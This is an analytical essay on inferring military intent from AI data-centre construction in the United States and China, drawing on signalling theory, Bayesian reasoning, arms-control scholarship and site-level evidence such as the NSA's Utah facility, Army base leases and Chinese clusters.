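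The study has three case studies, on military AI, on governments' promotion of "democratic AI" and on companies' releases of language models. The last treats Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a similar product as a costly signal, because the company gave up an early start. The decision revealed something about the company, but a foreign government would learn little from it about Washington. CSET also warns that companies may have interests at odds with those of their home countries and may think about costs differently, and it notes that not all signals are intentional. It advises practising with signals in tabletop exercises and in talks with rivals, which seems sensible for clusters, since neither side has an agreed way of reading them.

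Spending is no better as proof of peaceful intent. Patell and Guest consider a state that might be about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get its way in everything and keep doing so. They doubt that such an advantage is technically likely, but a rival might fear it and attack first. Paying a large sunk cost would not reassure the rival, because an aggressive state would pay it too. Both a restrained state and an aggressive one would want to avoid the attack, and the aggressive one has more to gain because it could dominate everyone afterwards. Public promises are slightly better evidence, but Patell and Guest are unsure that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state would have less reason to fear foreign opinion.

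Whoever commits tens of billions of dollars to a cluster almost certainly expects AI to be important. A speech about AI is weaker evidence of that expectation. But a company that wants to sell chatbots and a government that wants to win a war both expect AI to be important, so an observer can't distinguish them by cost alone.

### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule gives the exact amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Let "bid" mean that a government plans to use a cluster to gain a military advantage over its rival. Then:

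P(bid | cluster) = P(cluster | bid) × P(bid) ÷ [P(cluster | bid) × P(bid) + P(cluster | no bid) × P(no bid)]

The bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability of a bid once the observer has seen the cluster. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose an analyst initially thinks a bid is 20% likely. The probability that a giant cluster gets built is 0.95 if there is a bid and 0.80 if there isn't, because companies would still build one for the customers they expect.

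0.95 × 0.20 ÷ (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.19 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 23%

After watching one of the largest construction projects in the world, the analyst should raise their estimate of the probability of a bid by three percentage points.

Now suppose the analyst learns something much less conspicuous, such as a genuine order reserving most of the chips for the armed forces. The chance of finding such an order is only 0.30 if there is a bid, since governments keep secrets, and 0.02 if there is no bid.

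0.30 × 0.20 ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80) = 0.06 ÷ 0.076 ≈ 79%

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is about 1.2 for the cluster (0.95 to 0.80) and 15 for the order (0.30 to 0.02). Not finding the order is weak evidence against intent and lowers the 20% to about 15%.

Analysts who start from different beliefs will still disagree afterwards:

| Belief in a bid beforehand | After seeing only the cluster | After seeing only the order |
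|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 44% |
| 20% | 23% | 79% |
| 60% | 64% | 96% |

The least certain number is the 0.80, the chance that a giant cluster would be built without a military reason. In a country with no paying customers for AI, that chance might be 0.10, and the same building would then raise the probability of a military reason from 20% to about 70%. The evidence is therefore weak because of the commercial boom, and it would get stronger if construction continued after the boom ended. The number may also be lower in China, where chips are scarcer. If the government there has a say in who gets them, a very large, purely commercial cluster is less likely to be built, though outsiders can't reliably estimate how much less likely.

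Counting every new cluster as fresh evidence would also be a mistake. If an analyst treated ten clusters as ten independent facts, each with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, the analyst's belief would rise from 20% to about 58%. But one commercial boom could explain all ten. If it does, so that either all of them are built or none are, the belief rises only to 23%, regardless of the number of clusters.

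### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Yarhi-Milo's research suggests that governments often don't reason like this. She read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and American views of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term. She studied what kind of evidence people used to judge the other side's intentions, not whether they were right.

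Intelligence services had spent years counting weapons, so they relied mainly on those counts to answer other questions as well. Late in 1937, the British Chiefs of Staff judged that Germany's generals were unlikely to think their army strong enough for a land offensive before 1939–40. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany wouldn't be ready for war before January 1942. That November the British military attaché in Berlin expected war in the autumn of 1939, because the German army would then be at its most efficient. He was right about the date, but he and the Chiefs of Staff had all assumed that Germany would fight when its forces were ready.

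Political leaders paid more attention to personal meetings and to events that shocked them. After meeting Hitler in 1938, Neville Chamberlain believed Hitler would keep his word. He gave up that belief only when Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia the following March. Reagan's talks with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change his view of the Soviet Union. Civilian leaders in the three cases did not treat the other side's arms as their main evidence of its long-term intentions, though a buildup did make them ask about those intentions.

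Costly acts didn't settle these arguments either. Carter changed his mind about Soviet aims after the invasion of Afghanistan, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought Moscow was merely opportunistic. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, didn't change his view of the Soviet Union even after Gorbachev had made costly concessions. Under Bayes' rule, people who start with different beliefs can still disagree after seeing the same evidence, as in the table above. But evidence with a high likelihood ratio should at least shift their beliefs, and some of the officials Yarhi-Milo studied didn't change theirs at all.

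If the pattern Yarhi-Milo found holds for AI, satellite estimates will carry more weight with intelligence agencies than with the leaders they brief. Agencies favour things they can count, such as megawatts and H100-equivalents. A president might be more impressed by a conversation at a summit, or by a damaging cyberattack in which AI played a part. This extrapolates from three cases, all of Western democracies judging undemocratic rivals, and the evidence doesn't show how leaders in Beijing judge Washington. Because a commercial data centre isn't a weapon, an agency might also treat it as an economic matter and draw no military conclusion.

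Yarhi-Milo also found a circular argument in the American intelligence estimates. Analysts assumed something about Soviet intentions in order to forecast Soviet forces, then used the forecast as evidence of Soviet intentions. Estimates of computing power could easily become circular too. An analyst who suspects a secret military programme might assume that an unexplained hall is full of smuggled Nvidia chips rather than older Chinese ones. That assumption would raise the estimate of the hall's computing power, and someone else could then cite the high figure as a sign of a secret programme.

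### The case for planning on capability alone

A cautious government might decide not to rely on any of this inference for its safety. Sebastian Rosato makes the case for this caution in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). He argues that even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force, and they can lie. Peaceful and aggressive states both have reasons to mislead. Outsiders can look for indirect evidence in a state's political system, ideology, treaties or choice of weapons, but Rosato thinks none of it is reliable. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, governments couldn't even agree on which weapons were offensive. And if a state did learn its rival's present intentions, those intentions could change with a new leader or a shift in the balance of power. He concludes that great powers have to treat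 a rival's growing strength as a threat.

Clusters strengthen this argument in some ways. A government with the legal powers could take over the chips in a finished cluster much faster than a rival could build its own, so a planner who waited for proof of military intent might have no time to catch up. AI chips are also harder to sort into offensive and defensive than the weapons of 1932 were. Patell and Guest add that a state's aims may change as dominance comes within reach, which they call a type shift, so even an honest assurance given today would not be reliable. Scholars currently disagree about whether something like this has happened in China. One of the letters in Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence*, argues that Beijing has become more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown, even if its goals are the same as before. It replies to three scholars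 who had found more continuity in what China wants, and who have since answered their critics.

Rosato is right that governments can't be certain of a rival's intentions, but he concludes too quickly that they should judge by capability instead. A government that can't be sure of a rival's intentions may still know a good deal about them. In 1939 Britain couldn't have been certain about either Germany or the United States, but it saw Germany as the threat and the United States as a possible ally, even though the United States had far more industrial capacity. In the invented example, a government would be uncertain at both 15% and 79%, but it would be foolish to adopt the same policy for both.

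Some scholars think states can learn about each other's intentions from their arms policies. Charles Glaser, one of four scholars who replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues 2015), had argued earlier that a buildup can change a rival's view of whether a state wants more than security. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a more hopeful version, in which a peaceful state can find a gesture costly enough to be believed but safe enough to risk. They tested a model of this in the laboratory, where no one's survival was at stake. Patell and Guest's argument about sunk costs is a reason to doubt that such a gesture would ease a rival's fear of total dominance. Yet they also point out that a rival is unlikely to be sure that dominance is possible, that the United States is about to achieve it, or that the United States would use it to destroy anyone. Moderate reassurance might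 then be enough to prevent an attack.

Military capability is also harder to judge from a cluster than from a tank division. Computing power becomes military power only when someone has suitable models and data, and forces that can use the results. A planner who claims to look at capability alone must still estimate how much of a company's rented capacity the state could take over, how quickly, and at what cost to its own economy. The answers depend partly on what the government would be willing to do, so the estimate of capability includes a judgment about intent.

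If both sides always assume the worst, each will see the other's precautions as preparations, a problem known as the security dilemma. How much this matters depends on the precaution. At a 23% chance of a bid, a government should accept any measure whose downsides are less than 23% of the harm it would avert if the bid were real. Better defences for its own networks might well be justified at a much lower probability. A preventive attack on the cluster could start a war with a nuclear power, so a government would need far stronger evidence of a bid than the size of the building to justify one.

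## Telling military computing from civilian computing

An order reserving a cluster's chips for the armed forces would be strong evidence of a military purpose, but foreign analysts will rarely get to read one. They usually have to rely on what they can learn from outside, such as who owns the land, who rents the data halls and what kind of fence surrounds the site. Some of these signs are more common at military sites than at commercial ones, but the difference is smaller than one might expect. The American armed forces are narrowing it further by inviting private data centres onto their bases.

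### What happens when a cluster changes jobs

A cluster could answer chatbot questions in the morning and simulate missile attacks on an air base in the afternoon. To make the switch, the operator's scheduling software stops sending questions to some of the machines, which then load a different program and different data into their chips' memory. This takes minutes and requires no change to the cabinets, cabling, electrical substation or cooling fans.

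Simulating a nuclear explosion takes very precise arithmetic, which some of the newest AI chips do slowly. Weapons laboratories still consider this when they choose their machines. But intelligence analysis, cyber operations and war games with AI players don't need that precision.

The chips in a big training run work in step, so their electricity demand can jump and drop together, while demand from a chatbot tends to follow its users' daily schedule. Someone with the meter readings could perhaps tell training from inference, but not whose model it was. Finding that out would require the operator's records or access to the machines, which a state would probably grant only under an agreement.

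### Signs that an outsider can look for

There seems to be no published count of how often each sign appears at commercial sites, so the frequencies here are rough judgements.

| Sign | At large commercial sites | Value as evidence of military use |
|---|---|---|
| Military land | Rare, but spreading in the United States | Moderate and falling |
| Military tenant | Common at the big cloud companies, as one customer among many | Strong only if the tenant reserves most of the site |
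| Military procurement records | Rare for a whole site | Strong |
| Fence, guards, cameras | Nearly universal | Almost none |
| Air defence | Very rare before 2026 | Fairly strong |
| Backup generators | Nearly universal | Almost none |
| Power plant on site | Common at the newest giant sites | Almost none |
| Structure built to survive an attack | Rare | Moderate, but hard to see from above |
| Secrecy about tenants and equipment | Common | Little |

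Being on military land is now a weaker sign that a computing cluster is military. In October 2025 the Air Force offered private developers about 3,100 acres at five bases, according to AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers*. The developers will own the buildings and sell most of the computing commercially. In Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*, officials say that the Air Force does not guarantee to use any of the computing. They also hope to move the base fence where they can, so that the companies' staff need not pass through military security. AI chips arriving at Edwards, a test base in the Californian desert, would therefore probably not be for a weapons programme.

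A lease on a military base brings other apparent signs of military use with it. The land comes with patrols, and CoStar, a property news service, lists established security perimeters among the features commercial developers look for. Suppose an analyst thinks that military land, patrols and independent power are each three times as likely at a military site as at a commercial one. Treating them as independent evidence would multiply the odds of a military purpose by 27, but the correct multiplier is 3 if one lease explains all of them.

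Independent power is a particularly poor clue to whether a site is military. Colossus 2 has its own power plant, and so do other commercial sites whose owners don't want to wait for a grid connection. In November 2026 the Army offered land for data centres at nine more bases. It will reject any proposal that doesn't include a power plant (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*), and the developer must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen, 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*). The extra generating capacity at these sites will serve the base whether military or civilian customers use the chips.

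Air defences would be a more informative sign of military use, since companies do not normally own them. But a government might now defend a purely commercial site because its economy depends on it. *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

Procurement records are probably the best of these clues, at least in a country that publishes them. In 2009 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, said little about the data centre it planned in Utah. But the Army Corps of Engineers, which needed contractors, published the floor areas on its website, as Data Center Knowledge noticed. Congressional records listed $9.3 million for a vehicle inspection building and $6.8 million for perimeter fencing, according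 to a news report quoted in *NSA Building Massive Data Center in Utah* (Schneier, 2009). China's armed forces publish some tenders, but nothing comparable to Congress's itemised construction budgets.

Records can mislead too. The NSA hired Utah's Military Installation Development Authority, a state agency, to provide the utilities for its site. In April 2026 the same agency approved a project area for Stratos, a private data centre and energy scheme covering about 40,000 acres. A foreign analyst who matched names across the two sets of documents could easily suspect an intelligence project. But the agency's job, according to Utah Public Radio's *How Utah policy changes cleared a path for Stratos data center project* (2026), includes supporting development near military bases, and Stratos has a celebrity investor, Kevin O'Leary, who talks to the press about it. (The agency had paused its part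 by July and was waiting for permit requests, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Designing the Box Elder County data center is ‘full steam ahead’* (2026).)

### Two campuses in Utah

The NSA's Utah Data Center is in Bluffdale, south of Salt Lake City. Novva, a commercial landlord, has a campus in nearby West Jordan with about the same total floor area.

| | Utah Data Center | Novva |
|---|---|---|
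| Land | National Guard post | 100-acre commercial campus |
| Total floor area | About 1 million sq ft | About 1 million sq ft when complete |
| Data halls | 100,000 sq ft | Roughly 840,000 to 940,000 sq ft |
| Power | 65 MW | 175 MW when complete |
| Backup | Generators with three days of fuel | Generators inside the building |
| Security | Own police force, vehicle inspection, intrusion detection | Drone flights, a robot dog with facial recognition |

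Most of the figures for the NSA site come from The Salt Lake Tribune, which also describes a structure designed to withstand a major physical attack. The Novva figures come from Data Center Frontier's *As It Expands, Novva Data Centers Sees Design, Tech As Differentiators* and an announcement by the publicity firm JSA.

The land, the police force and the vehicle inspection building would all help an analyst classify the sites correctly. The machinery would help much less, because both sites have chillers, backup power and a substation, and Novva's generators aren't visible from above.

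The power density of the NSA's data halls was probably unusual when they were built, but today it would look like that of an ordinary AI site. The halls take up only about a tenth of the NSA site. Dividing each site's power by the area of its halls gives about 650 watts per square foot for the NSA and around 200 for Novva, though this overstates the gap because the NSA's 65 megawatts runs the whole complex.

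The NSA was fairly open about its Utah data centre building. It held a groundbreaking ceremony in January 2011 with a US senator and more than 200 people, according to NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011). KCUR's *Booting Up* (2013) reports that local data centre operators later got a limited tour and that 145,000 people a day could see the complex from the motorway. The agency kept quiet about the equipment inside, and outside estimates of the site's storage capacity differed by a factor of 200. Commercial developers often disclose less about who will use a site, as with the QTS campus at Cedar Rapids.

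The NSA built its Bluffdale site mainly to store intercepted messages, so it is an imperfect stand-in for a military AI cluster, but it shows that size is a poor guide to military importance. *Utah's Data Centers, 2026* (Utah Legislature, 2026) puts data centre capacity at about 50 megawatts in Bluffdale and 620 in West and South Jordan, including sites under construction, so a ranking by megawatts would put one of America's best-known intelligence facilities near the bottom.

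### How both governments mix the two

The Chinese state presses companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology, staff and facilities under a policy called military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015. Chinese officials have used the phrase less since Washington began citing it as a reason for sanctions, but they pursue much the same aims under other names. A 2010 law also lets the government requisition civilian property when it mobilises for war.

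The policy is a reason to think that the Chinese military could get computing time on a civilian cluster. But it applies to the whole country, so it raises suspicion of every Chinese site about equally and doesn't help identify those that do military work. A site-by-site count of military ties, like the one by the intelligence firm Strider and the think tank SCSP, is more useful for that.

The American military relies more on contracts. Since 2022 the Pentagon has bought cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under joint contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. Its most secret work runs in separate facilities with no connection to the public internet, but less sensitive work can run in the same buildings as civilian customers' work.

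The armed forces also use commercial AI models. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that it had put its model Claude into a top-secret system, where the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons could test it for risks. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had later sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government had refused any restrictions. The dispute over these terms went to court. A data centre running Claude would look the same from outside under either side's terms.

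The Army's plans go further than the Air Force's. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) names the investment firm Carlyle for 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data centre operator CyrusOne for 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The companies would pay for the buildings and run them. According to Nieberg, the Army would get access to computing power in exchange for the land, and Truthout reports that the developers may sell the surplus commercially. Neither deal was final when the Army announced them in March.

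The Army says its projects will "enhance computational capability for the warfighter", while the Air Force says its own will mainly serve commercial customers. Two such campuses could look identical. *以土地换算力* ("land for computing power"), by the Chinese business journalist 李, describes the Army's long-term aim as a combined campus for commercial computing, sensitive military data and power generation, which is a fair summary of the Army's announcements.

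Civilian agencies are offering land as well. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* notes that the government's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for agencies to find federal and military sites suitable for rapid construction. That July the Energy Department picked four of its own sites, including Savannah River in South Carolina, where it also processes tritium for nuclear weapons.

### The arms control "dead zone"

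The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have a theory of why this mixing makes restraint difficult, based on two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look closely to catch a violation, and if integration is high, a close look also exposes trade secrets and weaknesses in other weapons.

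| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits that satellites could check | Warships: limits with little or no inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: intrusive inspections, which states accepted | Satellites since the 1970s, cyber weapons: the "dead zone", with almost no agreements |

Missiles became easier to tell from civilian rockets over time, while space weapons became harder to tell from civilian spacecraft. In 1964 American negotiators wanted inspectors to tell Soviet missiles from space rockets, since both used the same launch pads. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos and the space rockets still used open pads, so the Americans stopped asking for inspections and the two sides agreed on limits. Spacecraft became more versatile, and one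 that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons ended without an agreement.

In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect AI to cut the time needed to convert civilian systems to military use from months to hours. They also think that verifying a limit on advanced models would require states to reveal their algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, which no major power would accept.

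Military and civilian users buy the same chips from the same suppliers, put them in the same kind of data hall, and can switch between jobs in minutes. A government's main choice is where to put its military machines, and the Army is choosing to put them alongside commercial ones.

Still, the evidence for the theory comes from 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only help weapons to work, such as microprocessors, and they put AI in that category. Their argument about AI is therefore an untested extension of the theory. Only five of the 24 fell in the dead zone, and states did agree on a treaty covering one of those, biotechnology, though the treaty has no working verification system.

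Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the theory to computing hardware and places it somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. A large cluster is easy to see and its chips come from a concentrated supply chain, but an inspector checking what it was doing could also learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. This problem would affect a limit on military use alone more than a limit on the total number of chips, which would not require anyone to tell military chips from civilian ones.

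### A cartel to make military systems recognisable

Vaynman and Volpe think that governments could deliberately create the missing differences between military and civilian AI. The superpowers put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, which also happened to make them easier to count. For AI, Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies to agree on ways to make military systems recognisable. Members might have to embed a digital watermark in every military model, use special chips for military work or develop military systems on networks with no outside connection. Members would audit one another, and states outside the group would have to adopt the standards before buying advanced military AI or receiving security guarantees.

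Companies could have selfish reasons to join. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. AI companies want government contracts, so a government could buy only from companies that meet the standards.

Enforcement is the hardest part because a watermark identifies only the systems whose owners have chosen to mark them. A cheating state would run an unmarked military model on a civilian cluster, and catching it would require the kind of access that put AI in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe reply that early commitments make later deception harder, and point out that Iran's existing obligations made its nuclear work harder to hide. But a state that already has a large commercial cluster would need only different software to cheat, whereas Iran needed centrifuges and uranium.

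They acknowledge that the cartel could work only if a secret lead would be brief and of limited value. People who expect AI to be broadly useful but not decisive, like electricity, can tolerate a little cheating. The people most worried by a rival's clusters can't, because they fear that the first country to build a much better model will dominate all the others.

Excluding countries from the cartel would also cause problems. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, one of the models for the cartel, kept India from buying sensitive technology until 2008. States outside an AI cartel would have the same grievance and might have better alternatives, such as AI systems that anyone can download. Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI has spread too widely for any single country to control, and cite the Chinese company DeepSeek's progress despite American chip restrictions. The same spread would weaken a cartel.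 Including China would help a great deal, but the United States would then be writing rules with the country whose access to chips it is trying to restrict.

Keeping the systems apart would also lose much of their value. Armed forces buy commercial models and chips because companies improve them quickly and spread the cost over millions of customers. A special military chip would have a far smaller market and would probably fall behind. If the armed forces needed 100 megawatts in a crisis but only 20 on an ordinary day, 80 megawatts of capacity would usually stand idle at a separate site, whereas the owner of a shared site could sell it. A clearly marked military cluster would also be easier for an enemy to target.

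A government could try separation on a small scale by giving its most sensitive work a few dedicated sites and publishing their locations. In return, a rival might worry less about the unmarked clusters, but only if it believed they were civilian. The Army's latest offer commits it to sharing sites instead, under 25-year leases.

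## How Americans and Chinese have read each other's data centres

Americans who write about China's data centres mostly look for links between the owners and the armed forces, while Chinese who write about America's mostly discuss what Washington has announced. Think tanks and academics produce most of this commentary, because intelligence agencies keep their judgements about particular sites secret and publish only general ones. In March 2025, for example, the US Annual Threat Assessment judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That judgement concerns China's overall ambitions, so it can't help an analyst tell a military data centre from a civilian one.

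### Eighty-eight organisations with ties

*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) is a detailed American study by Strider, a private intelligence firm, and SCSP, a non-profit associated with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It says that China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024, a figure that comes from an analyst at a consultancy attached to China's industry ministry. Elsewhere it applies the same figure to centres built or under construction, which is a stricter test. Strider's own search found 207 centres that Chinese sources call "intelligent computing" or "supercomputing" centres. Of these, 106 were at least partly in operation and 101 had only been announced.

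Strider then identified 318 organisations that owned or ran these centres or supplied their AI technology. Most were companies, but 77 were government bodies and 13 were universities or research institutes. Adding the companies' direct parents, of which there were 602, brought the total to 856. (The two numbers add up to 920. Some parents were perhaps on the first list already, but the study doesn't explain the gap.)

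Of the 856 organisations, 88 have what the study calls documented ties, which means that they meet at least one of these conditions:

- A tie to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Being a registered supplier is enough, and so is being on Washington's list of "Chinese military companies". This applies to 59 organisations.
- A tie to the defence industry, such as buying from or selling to a state arms conglomerate. This applies to 53.
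- A link to an organisation on an American restriction list, as its owner, subsidiary, supplier or customer. This applies to 29.

Many organisations meet more than one condition, since the three numbers add up to 141.

These ties fall well short of showing that the military uses a data centre. Each tie belongs to an organisation, or only to its parent company, and the study doesn't trace it to a particular building. A registered supplier might sell the PLA computing time, or it might sell office software. A company could meet the third condition without dealing with the armed forces at all.

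By the same test, the owners of at least four of the five largest American sites would have military ties. Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft have Pentagon cloud contracts, and Elon Musk's AI company has a Pentagon award. A Chinese analyst who concluded from this that all four were military sites would be badly wrong, even if they host some military work.

It is also hard to know whether 88 out of 856, about 10%, is a lot. Large Chinese companies often deal with the state, and the study doesn't report how many of them would meet the same conditions. It does allow a rough comparison with more than 2,000 companies that had registered AI software with China's internet regulator. Strider screened them and found that 208, also about 10%, had ties. On these figures, companies that build data centres are no more likely to have military ties than other Chinese AI companies.

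Two of the study's examples suggest that a data centre's ties are a poor guide to its use. The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, launched in 2022, advertises "smart military" services, including drone development, military databases and data analysis for combat. Huawei helped to found it, but the other two founders are state-owned companies that are on no American restriction list. One founder of an underwater data centre off the island of Hainan is under American sanctions, and another is a registered PLA supplier. Yet Strider and SCSP describe the Hainan centre as running chat assistants based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An analyst who looked only at ownership would probably have thought Hainan more likely than Chengdu to be a military site.

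Chengdu's advertisement is better evidence than any of the ties, but it shows only that the centre wants military customers. The study doesn't name any that have signed up, yet Strider and SCSP write that new, large AI data centres "are servicing military applications". They have stronger evidence that the PLA buys AI software. For instance, a company in Xiamen that sells a model for planning strikes and managing intelligence has 14 senior military bodies among its clients, though the study doesn't establish where those clients run the model. Strider and SCSP also acknowledge that there is no direct evidence that the military uses the language models made by Zhipu, a registered PLA supplier that Washington put on a restriction list in January 2025.

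The study's figure for China's total capacity sounds more alarming than it should. Strider counted more than 750 exaflops and compared this with an official target of 105 exaflops of AI computing by 2025. But over half of the 750 was in centres that had only been announced, and Strider expected many to take five to ten years to reach full capacity. The count also mixes figures for 16-bit arithmetic with figures for 32-bit arithmetic, as Strider explains. One H100 does roughly a thousandth of an exaflop in 16-bit arithmetic, so if all the figures were 16-bit, the total would be:

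750 exaflops ÷ 0.00099 exaflops per H100 ≈ 760,000 H100-equivalents

That is about half of what Colossus 2 has today. If all the figures were 32-bit, Strider's conversion would double the result, and the whole Chinese list would about equal Colossus 2. The list probably leaves out some big commercial campuses, because it includes only facilities that Chinese sources describe in particular terms. Even so, the total is not evidence that China was about to overtake the United States.

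In their study, Strider and SCSP describe the buildout as a state-driven campaign for lasting advantage and "not a market trend". According to AFCEA's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, Strider's chief executive told reporters that China sees AI as an "existential race", and the head of SCSP called it a zero-sum game. The study's policy chapter gives a more mixed picture, describing vouchers that help small companies rent computing, subsidies from city governments that want an AI industry, and encouragement for pay-as-you-go pricing. Beijing certainly directs much of the construction, but a government can do that for economic reasons.

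### Wuhu, Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang

Reports about particular places in China tend to give more weight to commerce. The best-known site is in Wuhu, a farming city on the Yangtze, where builders are turning rice fields on a 760-acre island into server farms. An executive at a supplier to one of the projects called it the "Stargate of China", comparing it with the American data centre venture Stargate. OODA Loop's *'Stargate of China' plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower* uses the nickname in its headline, but the article itself is less dramatic. Fifteen companies have invested a total of $37 billion, about 7% of the $500 billion that Stargate's backers promised, and the cluster is meant to help meet growing consumer demand.

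Lam Tran, an American policy analyst writing in Asia Times (2025), also reads Wuhu as a commercial project, an inference site for Shanghai, Hangzhou and Nanjing. Chatbot users want quick replies, so it helps to have the chips near a big city. Many of China's earlier centres were in the remote west and had been built for training, just as demand was shifting to inference. Tran cites reports that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle in 2025, and notes that Xi Jinping had criticised over-investment in AI. If even half of it was idle, subsidies and bad forecasts would explain the building boom better than a military plan would. The armed forces could still use the chips, though, and idle ones would be the easiest to take over.

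Inner Mongolia has more of the giant campuses that satellites can measure, including Huawei's at Horinger, and a second centre at Ulanqab, once known as China's potato capital. *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua carried in People's Daily, says the region's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in under two years, to 363,000 petaflops in August 2026. If that were all 16-bit arithmetic, it would equal about 367,000 H100s, a quarter of Colossus 2. Xinhua's report is publicity for the region, and the foreign journalists who followed in November also treated the data centres mainly as an economic story. CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026) contrasts Chinese firms that are "racing to catch up" with American ones that face local opposition. *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data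 centres* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, is about livelihoods and the water supply in a dry region.

American attention to data centres in Xinjiang has centred on smuggled chips. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in China's western deserts, mostly in Xinjiang. Bloomberg relied on documents such as investment approvals and tenders, which show what a company hopes to buy but not necessarily what it got. Because the Chinese government has detained and closely watched large numbers of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, an American reader may well suspect that a data centre there is for surveillance. Strider and SCSP describe a company that helped develop a spyware app allegedly used against Uyghurs, but the company is from Xiamen, on the other side of the country, and they don't connect it to any data centre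 in Xinjiang.

Strider's list puts Xinjiang among the ten regions with the most AI data centres but leaves out Inner Mongolia, probably because it counts centres regardless of size. An analyst who relied on the list would look hardest at Xinjiang, even though they would start with Inner Mongolia if they counted megawatts.

### A proposed Manhattan Project and Stargate

Washington's language about AI became much more martial in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as humans at every mental task. This was the first of 32 recommendations in a report that the commissioners approved unanimously, as Cleveland (2024) told the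 press in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*.

The commission had itself judged that Beijing was trying to get to AGI first. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, called its evidence threadbare. Even Strider and SCSP, who see China's leaders as ambitious, note that Beijing has never published an overall policy on AGI. Chinese institutes do work on it, and some of their researchers have urged the government to pursue it. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents a debate between a believer and a sceptic over how committed China's policymakers and investors are to AGI.

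Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, so such a project might look from above like an ordinary commercial boom.

Two months later, President Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank and announced Stargate, a private joint venture. He promised "colossal data centers" and "big, beautiful buildings", according to the transcript at The American Presidency Project. Fortune (2025) reported that Stargate's first funders included the Japanese company SoftBank and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. A secret American weapons programme would be unlikely to take money from foreign investors.

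China's Foreign Ministry said nothing about either announcement at its press briefing the next day, and no reporter asked. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2024*, reporters asked about Pakistan, Brazil and Russia's nuclear doctrine. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on January 22, 2025*, one reporter mentioned Oracle's Larry Ellison, who had been on the stage with Trump, but only to ask whether he might buy TikTok. Two briefings are weak evidence of what the government thought, but they suggest that the announcements didn't alarm Beijing enough for the ministry to arrange a question, as Chinese officials can do through state media.

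The fullest Chinese analysis of Stargate is Li and Yang's (2025) *美国"星际之门项目"对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示* ("the challenges and lessons of America's Stargate Project for China's AI development"). Both work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the science ministry commissioned the research, so officials may read it. The paper describes Stargate as a national strategy, explicitly aimed against China, to preserve American technological supremacy.

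Li and Yang list mostly economic dangers. They expect tighter export controls on chips, American control of technical standards, and stronger competition for markets and skilled people. They also worry that the United States could use AI to break into Chinese networks and steal data. They don't discuss whether the new data centres would be used to plan campaigns or design weapons, and they don't estimate how many chips the sites would hold.

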